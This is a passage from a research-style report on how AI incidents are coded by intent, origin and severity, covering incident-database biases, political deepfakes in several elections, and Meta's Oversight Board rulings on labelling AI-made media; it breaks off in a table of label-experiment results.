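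Finally, suppose that the coders make only six mistakes, each time calling a severe unintentional case intentional because the results were so bad. This moves six of the 12 severe unintentional cases into the intentional group, which now has 34 severe cases out of 106, or 32.1%. The unintentional group has 6 out of 94, or 6.4%. The ratio rises to 5.0.

Six biased mistakes therefore distort the result more than 40 random ones. They would also be hard to spot, because the biased codes agree with the correct ones in 97% of cases, for a kappa of 0.94. Random errors make intent look less important than it is, so intent may still matter even if unreliable codes give a weak result. If the result is very strong, someone should check whether the coders knew the outcomes.

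With only 40 severe cases, chance could also affect the result. Even if every incident were coded correctly, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 1.3 to 4.3 for the intent ratio and 0.7 to 2.1 for the synthetic media ratio. These intervals overlap so much that a real test would need many more severe incidents to show with confidence which code predicts severity better.

### Which incidents get recorded

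Coding every recorded incident correctly can't correct for the incidents that were never recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in English passes these filters easily, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably doesn't.

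Many of these filters depend on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about. The data therefore depends heavily on what interests journalists and these contributors.

Selective press coverage can change the result of a severity test. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 deliberate harms and 100 of 1,000 accidental ones are severe, so intent doesn't predict severity. Reporters cover every severe case. They also cover half of the 900 mild deliberate cases, because deepfakes make good stories, but only a tenth of the 900 mild accidents. The database then contains 550 deliberate harms, of which 18% are severe, and 190 accidents, of which 53% are severe. Accidents appear almost three times as likely to be severe only because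 reporters covered a smaller share of the mild ones.

The bias can also go the other way and make deliberate harm look worse than it is. Attackers don't disclose their attacks, and failed attacks mostly go unreported, so a database may contain only the attacks that worked. Mengesha and colleagues found the data on AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams so poor that they declined to say whether either was becoming more harmful.

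The changing share of intentional incidents is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), written before generative AI was widely available, found some malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in the database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now puts the intentional share at about half. Generative AI has surely made some kinds of deliberate harm easier, but reporters have also become more interested in deepfakes, and the counts can't separate the two effects.

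One record can also cover thousands of victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, each involving one person, and 12 for 2025, together covering between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Two broad entries accounted for almost all of the increase in instances, including one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

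The OECD's monitor, by contrast, can split one event into several records. It had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories. Both databases probably miss nearly all cases. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 4 million conversations in 2025 met their definition. That estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the actual number would far exceed the number of records.

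Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The choice can decide the result of a severity test. Counting each entry once gives a warning about thousands of users the same weight as a single prank, while counting each victim once could let two or three entries outweigh all the rest. The sensible approach is to run the test on entries that describe individual events, then add the broader entries and report how much the result changes.

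### Ranking death and fraud together

A severity test also depends on how the scale compares different types of harm. The AI Incident Database hosts an older scale on which "severe" harm can mean that a few people were killed or gravely injured, or that financial, political or other interests were significantly disrupted across a region or country. The same rating covers events that almost had these results. A death, a regional financial disruption and a near miss can therefore all get the same score.

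Any single scale requires comparisons like these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using one severity scale for physical, financial, psychological and societal harm. The researchers raised one of its financial thresholds to $100 billion to fit the experts' intuitions about catastrophic losses, and acknowledged that this left a gap in the scale around $50 billion. They had to set the threshold somewhere, but a different one would have produced different ratings.

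The MIT scale avoids the problem at first, because Mylius doesn't claim that a given level means the same thing for different harms. But the tracker also lets users sort incidents by their highest rating for any type of harm, which treats a 4 for financial loss the same as a 4 for physical harm.

This matters for intent because deliberate and accidental incidents tend to involve different harms. Li and Bickersteth describe two men in China who used doctored videos to fool a government face recognition system, then issued fake invoices that cost the tax authority about $76 million. Intentional harm will tend to look worse on a scale that ranks this loss above a single death than on one that ranks it below. Comparing intentional and unintentional cases within each type of harm avoids the problem. Anyone who needs an overall answer should publish it under several weightings.

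### Is intentional harm worse?

It is reasonable to expect intentional harm to be worse, because a fraudster can choose vulnerable victims, repeat whatever works and change tactics when a bank responds. But an ordinary fault can affect everyone who uses a system, and it can continue for years because nobody is looking for it.

Some unintended harms are severe. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union article on more than a dozen wrongful arrests that followed police reliance on face recognition. Drivers have died while relying on driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. The MIT tracker rates a 2018 aviation incident 4 out of 5 for direct physical severity and classifies it as a system failure.

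Jiao and colleagues describe two cases that involved children but no malicious use. In the first, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot character. The researchers coded the main cause as over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. In the second, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

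These cases disprove the claim that severe harm requires bad intent, but not the weaker claim that intentional harm is more often severe. In the invented database, intent predicted severity even though 12 unintentional cases were severe. Testing the weaker claim requires the mild cases too, including false face matches that officers ignored and driver-assistance errors that drivers corrected in time.

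Vehicle crashes come closest to providing this, because US companies have to report them. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property rather than injuring people. These figures show how many minor accidents a database built from news stories could miss, but not how often driver assistance kills people, because the vehicles counted are more highly automated than those with driver assistance.

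The four grades of fault might also predict severity where a yes-or-no code doesn't, for example if wrongful arrests are worse in police forces that ignore repeated warnings about false matches.

Current evidence doesn't establish that intentional AI harm is generally worse than unintentional harm. Intent probably predicts severity for some harms, such as fraud, where the actor aims to cause the loss. But the setting may well matter more. Jiao and colleagues call the weapons detector's mistake an ordinary model error, and attribute its severity to the school's procedure, which didn't require anyone to check the alert before armed police responded. In a photo-sorting app, the same mistake would only have misfiled a picture of crisps.

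## Political deepfakes coded both ways

Political deepfakes are a useful test case because several research teams have recorded both what the fakes are like and their apparent purpose. None of the teams scored severity, but they recorded details relevant to it, such as whether an item was deceptive and how many people saw it.

### The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database

Researchers at Purdue University began building the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database in June 2023, with entries going back to 2017. Coders start from news stories and English-language social media posts, follow links to find more cases, and fill in the fields by hand (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*).

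Coders record whether an item is a deepfake or a cheapfake, which describes how it was made. They record whether the person who shared it presented it as real, separately from whether anyone has verified it. They also record its communication goals, such as reputational damage, political interference, satire or education. An item can have several goals, so a coder doesn't have to decide whether a cruel joke about a candidate was satire or an attack.

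Walker and colleagues wanted codes that other people could reproduce, but they acknowledge that assigning a goal "involves subjectivity and inference", and they don't report how often coders agreed. The coders work from the item, the post and the comments around it, but comments are better evidence of how an audience interpreted a fake than of what its maker intended.

The database also separates the harm an item depicts from any harm it reportedly caused. A fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon depicts violence, but the harm it caused was a dip in the stock market. Reported harm will be hard to fill in for most political fakes, because people see many messages and researchers can rarely trace a change of mind to one of them.

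### Realism and tone

Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, took a sample of 70 items from the database, all from the 2024 US presidential election. They sorted them by whether the item was realistic and whether it showed its subject in a good or a bad light:

| Type | Realistic? | Portrayal | Share | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Yes | Negative | 11.6% | 8 |
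| Glowfake | Yes | Positive | 10.1% | 7 |
| Foefake | No | Negative | 34.8% | 24 |
| Fanfake | No | Positive | 43.5% | 30 |

The percentages fit a total of 69 rather than 70, so one item seems to be missing from the breakdown.

Wack and colleagues conclude that most political deepfakes aren't meant to mislead anyone. If only darkfakes count as deceptive, about 12% of the sample is deceptive. But glowfakes can also mislead, for example by showing a politician giving a powerful speech that never happened, and including them raises the share to 22%. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval for the darkfake share would run from about 6% to 21%.

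Both dimensions are properties of the content, and Wack and colleagues infer intent from them. This is reasonable for a picture of a candidate as Darth Vader, since nobody expects viewers to take it literally. It works less well for a realistic fake, which could be a lie, a joke or a warning about deepfakes. An unrealistic fake can also influence people without deceiving them. Some fanfakes showed Donald Trump with P'Nut, a squirrel that became a cause for critics of government overreach after animal control killed it, and a voter could warm to Trump without believing the pictures were real.

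In the analysis's one direct test of origin, newer tools were no more likely than traditional editing techniques to produce darkfakes. This test is valuable because it compares AI-made items with others from the same collection, using the same codes. But it depends on about eight darkfakes, so it would rarely detect a difference even if newer tools were twice as likely to produce them.

### Seventy-eight uses of AI in elections

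In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's list of AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases.

A case counted as deceptive if, for example, someone had used AI to show a candidate saying something the candidate never said. Parodies, chatbots' wrong answers and campaigns' open use of AI counted as non-deceptive. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI clone of it to read typed messages to voters. Of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve the material rather than to mislead.

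The result depends on which cases are counted. Four were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses, and without them the non-deceptive share is 39 of 74, or 53%. An earlier version of the essay said that most of the uses weren't deceptive, which is true only of the smaller total. Chatbot errors, such as giving the wrong polling date, aren't intended to deceive, but they aren't deepfakes either, and leaving them out would raise the deceptive share.

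For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. For example, a voice impersonator could have recorded the New Hampshire robocall. One video on WIRED's list used a hired stage actor and no AI, which supports their argument and also shows how easily a video made without AI can end up on a list of AI incidents.

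They add that cheapfakes were much more common. In one cheapfake, an editor used jump cuts to remove the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found that misinformation about the 2024 US election used cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content.

### Why creators make AI visible

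Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, approached the question by asking the people involved. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, journalists, influencers and political consultants. They then sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was promotional:

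| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | Soft fake: a cloned candidate's voice singing | Auth fake: a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval |
| **Derogatory** | Deep roast: opposition leaders' faces swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure | Deep fake: a speech altered to include controversial statements |

They would keep the word "deepfake" for the last of these, which was uncommon in both countries.

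Indian creators had practical reasons to make their use of AI obvious. Some feared defamation suits or arrest. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, began adding a visible watermark after a deepfake of an actress caused a national scandal. Others worried about their reputations. The founder of one marketing firm said he would get no more work if people found out he was doing something shady. Being open about AI also had little downside. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav made one image more cartoonish because people who accepted its message "do not care whether the image is real".

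A visible sign of AI is therefore better evidence that the maker had something to lose than that the maker meant no harm, because a deep roast can be as hostile as a deepfake. Anonymous troll networks and foreign governments have less to fear from courts or clients, so those pressures won't make them label anything. Daepp and colleagues interviewed creators only in India, and people who agree to discuss their work with researchers have a reason to describe themselves as careful.

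### One candidate, three fakes

In the 2026 US midterms, at least three AI-made attack ads targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The ads are a test case for all these schemes.

One ad, from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, shows a realistic Talarico reciting social media posts that the real one wrote years earlier. The words "AI-generated" appear in a corner in easy-to-miss type, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Another ad, from his opponent Ken Paxton, shows Talarico scribbling in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about religion and gender, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The third shows him in a dress singing a parody of "Favorite Things", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade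 midterm election campaigns* (2026).

All three have the same origin and presumably the same ultimate purpose, to defeat Talarico, so coding by origin or by ultimate purpose doesn't separate them. They differ in whether the words were his and whether a viewer would think he had really performed them. A coder can record these differences as content or as the maker's immediate aim.

The ad with the real posts is the hardest to classify. It is realistic and negative, so Wack and colleagues' scheme makes it a darkfake. In Daepp and colleagues' scheme, it is a deepfake only if the use of AI is hidden, which depends on whether viewers notice the label. The Republican committee told Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that Democrats were panicking at "James Talarico's own words". Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, said in a story carried by the Californian broadcaster KION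 that he had missed the label on first viewing, and that seeing a candidate read old posts aloud "lands differently" and could reasonably count as deceptive. Farid has the better argument, because the ad conveys Talarico's opinions but also implies that he has now chosen to repeat them on camera.

The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) classifies Republican deepfake ads as harmful because they misrepresent candidates, "leading to misinformation and voter deception". It infers the effect on voters from the type of output. The effect on votes was probably small. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, and he won. One victory is weak evidence, though, since a candidate can lose votes because of an ad and still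 win.

### Counting AI ads

Spending on AI-made political ads rose from under $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns to $187 million in the 2026 midterms, according to Rogelberg and to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. These figures group ads by whether AI made them, so they include everything from a fabricated speech to a stock shot of a handshake.

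Most of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) found 33 AI ads by late May, 52% of them without a disclaimer. The group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 by September, 69% of them without one. Part of this change may come from how the group found the ads. In May it relied mainly on news reports and searches for disclaimers, and its own coders had only just begun to flag suspicious ads. Searching for disclaimers misses ads that lack them, so the true share without one is probably higher than 69%.

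American campaigns therefore seem less concerned with labeling their work than the Indian creators were. But an ad without a disclaimer may still be obviously artificial, and an undisclosed fake handshake doesn't deceive anyone about anything important, so coding whether a deepfake has a disclaimer is a poor substitute for coding whether it is deceptive.

### A week of posts in Canada

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) covers the federal election of April 2025 using ordinary posts rather than reported incidents. The dataset contains 187,778 posts with images, collected from X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days. The paper's detector flagged 5.86% of the images as AI-made, and the paper calls all of these deepfakes.

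In a test on similar images, the detector caught 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real pictures. Correcting for both errors gives a true share of about

(0.0586 − 0.008) / (0.779 − 0.008) = 6.6%.

The same error rates imply that about one flagged image in eight was genuine.

A second AI model then read each flagged post and assigned it one of seven intents: defamatory, conspiratorial, propaganda, fabricated, benign, hate or non-political. Benign and non-political posts made up 49% of the total. Livernoche and colleagues checked by hand how well a model had guessed the politics of 200 users, but report no such check on the intent codes. One of the seven intents, "fabricated", describes the content of an image, since it means that the image imitates realistic scenes or news photographs.

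On X, AI-made images were 7.9% of the images but received only 0.52% of the views, and politically harmful ones received 0.12%. Fabricated images, however, received more views than most other kinds of political fake. In this data, realism was a better indicator than AI origin of which political fakes people saw.

### What the counts miss

Critics of these reassuring figures can reply that researchers can count only the fakes that become public. A voice message in a family group chat may never reach a journalist, and Daepp and colleagues report that political campaigns send material directly to voters on encrypted messaging services. The Purdue database left out audio to keep its first phase manageable, so it would have excluded the New Hampshire robocall. The Canadian study covered only images.

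Local races also get less attention. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, studied text and images from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often didn't disclose it. They also mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who said a deepfake ad contributed to his defeat. Their data measures how much AI content campaigns produced, but not how much of it was deceptive.

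Missing cases matter most if deceptive fakes are harder to find than non-deceptive ones, as they probably are. If WIRED's list caught half of all non-deceptive uses but only a tenth of deceptive ones, the 39 recorded cases of each kind would represent 78 non-deceptive uses and 390 deceptive ones, making the deceptive share 83% instead of half. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the list may miss many cases, but point out that a similar list covering a somewhat longer period had only 133 entries.

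The Canadian study is a partial answer to the objection, because its sample wasn't limited to fakes that journalists had noticed, and about half were still benign or non-political. This evidence applies only to public images. The critics are right that nobody knows the proportion for private messages and audio.

### Cheaper fakes and more of them

The other main objection is that a few hundred dollars per fake is a small expense for one but a large one for thousands. A $3,000 budget buys ten fakes at $300 each, or 3,000 at $1 each. Even if someone could have made each item by hand, it doesn't follow that anyone would have made them all.

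Kapoor and Narayanan answer that producing fakes was never the bottleneck, because a fake still needs an audience. The people most willing to believe political misinformation already have plenty of it, so extra fakes mostly compete for the same attention.

Daepp and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that this always holds. Propagandists used to post the same message from hundreds of accounts, which made the campaign easy to spot. AI can word each post differently, a technique called "AIPasta". An Indian influencer told them that this variety helps get a hashtag trending without fact-checkers noticing. In this case, making posts easier to produce also makes them easier to distribute. AI also let small teams work in languages they didn't speak and turn text into video.

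When a campaign misrepresents how many people hold an opinion, the harm is barely visible to coders who look at one post at a time. Each post may be an ordinary opinion that contains nothing false and doesn't show a candidate's face. To capture the deception, a coder would need to record the whole campaign as one incident and note its aim.

The midterm spending is weaker evidence than it looks that AI led to more ads. The $187 million paid to promote the ads, and campaigns might have bought much of the same airtime for conventional attack ads. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said AI ads were cheaper and easier to make, which could mean more ads or just lower production costs.

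### Does AI origin predict deception?

Half of the AI uses weren't deceptive and most of the misinformation didn't involve AI, but origin could still predict deception. That depends on how often other election media were deceptive. If only 5% were, the 50% rate for AI-made media would make origin an excellent predictor.

Let *A* mean that an item is AI-made and *M* that it is misleading. The useful quantity is how many times as likely an AI-made item is to be misleading as any other item:

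*R* = *P*(*M* | *A*) / *P*(*M* | not *A*) = [*P*(*A* | *M*) / *P*(*A*)] / [*P*(not *A* | *M*) / *P*(not *A*)].

If cheapfakes outnumber AI fakes by seven to one, *P*(*A* | *M*) is 1/8. *R* then depends on how common AI is in election media generally. If 1% of all items are AI-made, *R* is about 14. If 12% are, *R* is about 1.05, and origin is almost useless. The higher figure is realistic for at least one setting, since Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a finding that AI generated roughly 12% of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 presidential election. But the seven-to-one ratio and the 12% come from different material, so combining them gives only an illustration.

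Collections that start from misleading items can show how often those items involve AI, but not how often AI-made items mislead. *Deepfake content in political communication* (Szabo and Bader, 2026), for example, analysed more than 400 misleading items with a focus on Romania, so it could estimate only the first rate. A proper test would draw a random sample of election media, real and fake, and code every item for origin and deception.

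Even that test would measure deception rather than harm, and it would apply only to politics, where many of the people making fakes have a reputation to protect. Daepp and colleagues argue that sexual deepfakes and scam ads have spread much further because their makers face no such restraint: "nudify" services operate where the law is unclear or unenforced, and scammers are already committing a crime.

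## Choosing what platforms label or remove

Social media companies have to decide what to do about individual posts, often within hours and knowing little about who made them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board to review disputed decisions about posts. The Board publishes long explanations of its rulings, which makes Meta a well-documented example. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but can reject its wider recommendations.

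### The looped video of President Biden

In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second video of President Biden with his adult granddaughter, with a caption calling him a paedophile. Someone had looped the moment when he touched her so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. In the original footage, he places an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kisses her cheek.

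At the time, Meta's manipulated media rule banned a video only if it was made or edited with AI, showed people saying words they never said, and would probably convince an average viewer. The Biden clip involved no AI, showed an action rather than speech, and was obviously looped. Meta left it up, and the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) upheld that decision. The New Hampshire robocall, sent two weeks before the ruling, would also have fallen outside the rule because it was audio.

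The Oversight Board called the rule incoherent because it covered fake speech but not fake actions, and video but not audio, even though fake audio can contain fewer clues that it is fake. The Board also objected to the rule's focus on AI. Almost all the experts it consulted agreed that the rule should ignore the technical method, since edits made without AI were more common and not necessarily less misleading. The Board added that nobody could reliably identify AI-made content at Facebook's scale.

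The Board's more basic complaint was that Meta hadn't said what harm the rule was meant to prevent. Under the human rights standards the Board applies, misleading people is not a sufficient reason to restrict a post. The Board wanted Meta to name specific harms, such as interference with the right to vote, and to cover manipulation by any method. It also wanted Meta to label manipulated media instead of removing it, unless the post broke another rule. A minority of the Board would have removed the Biden clip because it presented false evidence of a serious crime, and they doubted that a label could undo that.

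The Board did see one advantage in judging media by how it was made. Moderators are less likely to favour one political side when deciding whether a recording was altered than when deciding whether a political claim is true. This is a good argument for artifact-based rules, but it applies equally to looped clips and deepfakes, so it doesn't justify a rule limited to AI.

### Meta's three labels

Meta (2024), in *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*, agreed that labels were the better approach and went further than the Board had recommended. As well as labelling deceptive media, it would label AI-made images, video and audio in general. These general labels are the ones that first read "Made with AI" and annoyed photographers. Meta now has three labels:

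| Label | When it applies | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | The file carries a standard AI signal, or the user discloses the use of AI | Software, for still images; video and audio mostly depend on the user's disclosure |
| High Risk | Someone created or altered realistic media digitally, by any method, and it carries a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | Meta's in-house policy teams only |
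| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that AI was used | Meta's in-house policy teams only |

Meta's AI Info label describes an item's origin, while its High Risk label depends on the item's content and likely effect. Meta can apply any of the labels without working out what the poster intended.

Meta's AI Info label can still apply to trivial edits. Meta tells users that changing a photo's size or colour with an AI tool may leave a signal in the file that Meta uses to decide whether to add a label.

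The High Risk label shows that Meta accepted the Oversight Board's point about method. In November 2025, the Board found that Meta should have put that label on altered protest footage with chants supporting the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. The Board based its finding on the risk of deceiving the public during a major event.

These labels have fairly mild consequences. They don't push a post down in people's feeds, although anyone who tries to reshare it may see a pop-up. Meta does remove false claims under its *Misinformation* policy if they could contribute to imminent physical harm or are about how, when or whether people can vote. A copy of the robocall on Facebook would probably have qualified for removal under that policy, even if an impressionist had recorded it.

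Some fact-checkers think Meta sets the bar for its stronger labels too high. *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on an AI-Generated Video*, about a fake video of a Hungarian politician, argues for a label whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. It also says that satirical intent shouldn't exempt AI-made content. That seems right for a label that only describes origin, because a joke loses little from an accurate note about how it was made. It is less clear for High Risk labels, since Meta has given the Board evidence that labels become less effective over time, possibly because people see too many.

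### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings. Over the picture were the words "Live now" and the name of Haifa, an Israeli city where missiles were falling at about that time. The video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. Meta's software also sent it to outside fact-checkers, who had more posts than they could handle and never checked it.

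Meta's policy teams looked at the video only after the Oversight Board took up the case. They decided that it hadn't risked imminent physical harm and that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (March 2026), the Board agreed that Meta didn't have to remove the video but ruled that it should have carried a High Risk AI label. The ordinary AI Info label would have depended on the page disclosing its use of AI, and the Board pointed out that someone already posing as a news outlet wouldn't have done so.

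The Board also asked Meta for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content, covering provenance data, labels and disclosure. This looks like a reversal, since two years earlier it had told Meta not to treat deepfakes differently from other fakes.

The rulings are compatible because they concern different tasks. In 2024, the Board was discussing which deceptive posts Meta should act against, and it saw no reason for that to depend on whether AI was used. In 2026, it wanted people to be able to find out where any piece of media came from, including honest media. It argued that mixing rules about the origin of media with the misinformation rules could confuse people, because much AI-made content isn't meant to deceive. It also repeated its earlier view that preventing people from being misled doesn't by itself justify restricting speech. The Haifa video would still have met the test for a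 High Risk label if someone had made it with conventional special effects.

The new rules would depend on separating AI-made content from everything else, which the Board said in 2024 was not technically feasible at scale. It now recommends C2PA provenance data, watermarks and better detectors, while acknowledging that users can easily strip provenance data from a file. The Board had also worried that labelling only some fake photographs would make the unlabelled ones look trustworthy. That remains a problem, because only some of the output of Meta's own AI tools is labelled.

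Meta responded on 8 May 2026. It declined to create the separate standard, according to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* by Mansour, the Board's co-chair. Of the other six recommendations, it described one as already part of its work and three as partly implemented. It was still assessing whether it could use the High Risk labels more often and publish its penalties for failing to disclose AI use. Mansour says Meta has been assessing a few earlier recommendations for more than two years.

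### Behaviour as a stand-in for intent

The Haifa video eventually came down for reasons unrelated to AI. The Board thought the page looked suspicious and asked Meta about the people running it. Meta investigated and disabled three accounts: one for misrepresenting the user's identity, one because its owner also had a disabled account, and one for artificially boosting engagement. Disabling these accounts also removed the page and the video.

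The Oversight Board concluded that properly enforcing the rules on behaviour could have prevented the harm, and contrasted this with "content-based downstream mitigations prone to a high failure rate". The argument is persuasive for this page, which had 161,000 followers before anyone acted, but weaker for the video, which seems to have come from TikTok. The Board found several other versions on Meta's platforms weeks later, all unlabelled. Closing the dishonest page would have prevented its 700,000 views, but other accounts could still have spread the footage.

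In 2019, the disinformation researcher Camille François, then at the network analysis company Graphika, proposed describing online deception campaigns by their actors, behaviour and content, often shortened to "ABC". The actor is whoever runs the campaign. Behaviour covers the methods, such as fake accounts, automated posting or paying people to pose as ordinary citizens. Content is what the posts say or show. Alexandre Alaphilippe of the research group EU DisinfoLab later suggested adding distribution, meaning how a platform's design helps the material spread.

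Platforms can use behaviour as a proxy for intent. A platform can rarely prove why someone posted a fake, but it can see that one person controls several accounts or has lied about who they are. The Haifa page was eligible to earn money through a Meta programme, so whoever ran it may have wanted income, to spread propaganda, or both, and Meta could act without finding out which. Similarly, the FCC based its fine for the robocall on the false caller ID.

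The framework separates four of the Board's cases quite well:

| Post | Actor | Behaviour | Content | The Board's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped Biden video | A user who declined to comment | Nothing suspicious reported | Real footage, obviously edited, with an accusation | Leave it up |
| Haifa video | A page whose poster was in the Philippines | Posed as a news outlet; linked accounts broke rules on identity and engagement | Realistic AI footage presented as live | Add a High Risk AI label |
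| Scottish councillor | A Facebook user | Nothing suspicious reported | Realistic AI video of a politician smearing refugees | Remove it as hate speech |
| Buddhist monk | A self-described "AI narrator" | Disclosed the use of AI, but only on linked pages | Realistic AI video asking for support | Leave it up with an AI Info label |

A platform that relied on behaviour alone would have identified only the Haifa video. It would miss harmful posts by an ordinary user with one genuine account. It could also hurt innocent people, such as an activist hiding from a repressive government, who may use a false name and coordinate posts with friends in a way that can look much like an influence campaign.

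Rules about behaviour still require some judgement of intent. The identity rule in the Haifa case covers misrepresentation "to mislead or deceive others", so somebody has to infer an immediate aim. But that inference relies on account records that Meta holds, so behaviour codes are much easier for a platform to assign than for an incident database.

### When content or intent decides the case

An AI label can address the wrong harm. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* concerns a fake video in which a councillor welcomes refugees "even if they rape our women". A label would help her by making clear that she hadn't said this. It would do less for refugees, because the accusation against them would stay up.

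The majority of the Board had Meta remove the video because it accused refugees, as a group, of serious crimes. A minority read it as an attack on the councillor's supposed views, and therefore as political speech. The members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video wasn't hate speech. Most favoured a High Risk AI label, some preferred the milder AI Info label, and others wanted removal, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice. Knowing that the video was a deepfake didn't settle either disagreement.

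*Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Board made nine recommendations when it ruled on this video and on a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner, which it also ordered Meta to remove. In the councillor's case, the Board wanted heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share harmful deepfakes. Such penalties use repeated behaviour to identify people who are unlikely to be making an honest mistake.

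Origin matters more for sexual images. MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board called sexualised AI impersonations "non-consensual by default". A moderator may not be able to tell whether the person in a genuine intimate video agreed to its publication. But if the video is an AI fake, the person never took part in the scene, so it is reasonable to presume that they didn't agree. The video's origin is therefore good evidence about consent, and the platform doesn't need to know whether the maker wanted money or revenge.

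Fraud is harder to separate from intent. The Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026) describes an AI-generated monk who appears to take part in a real peace march across the southern United States. He asks for "warmth, love and prayers", and the caption includes a request for support and a link to a page with subscriptions for sale. The page's operators call it an unofficial fan project and say they may donate any money left after costs to events like the march.

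The Board found that the video should have carried an AI Info label, but it split over whether the post was a scam. The majority relied on the disclaimers and noted that the post made no urgent request and didn't directly solicit donations. The minority thought the video was intended to deceive, because the monk says "we", as though he were on the march, and viewers have to click through to other pages to learn that he isn't real.

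The minority has the stronger case about the video's effect, since few people who scroll past it will read the creator's profile. But carelessness could also explain a badly placed disclaimer. The Board recommended that Meta stop requiring signs of urgency before it treats a charity appeal as fraud. This is sensible because a scammer can easily make an appeal without urgency, which was only a rough indicator of dishonesty.

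### Testing labels about origin and harm

These rules assume that labels change what people believe or do. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. The experiments compared *process* labels, which describe how an image was made, with *harm* labels, which warn that it could mislead. All the images were AI-generated, and journalists or fact-checkers had already found each one misleading.

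Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, and said how likely they were to share it, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim. The first experiment, in October 2023, used 14 posts and labels adapted from real platforms. The second, that December, used 29 posts and combined two process messages ("generated using artificial intelligence" and "edited or digitally altered") with a warning that the image "could mislead people".

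This table gives the change in belief, in standard deviations, compared with the unlabelled posts. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages that Wittenberg and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Label | Type | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI-generated | Process | −0.14 |
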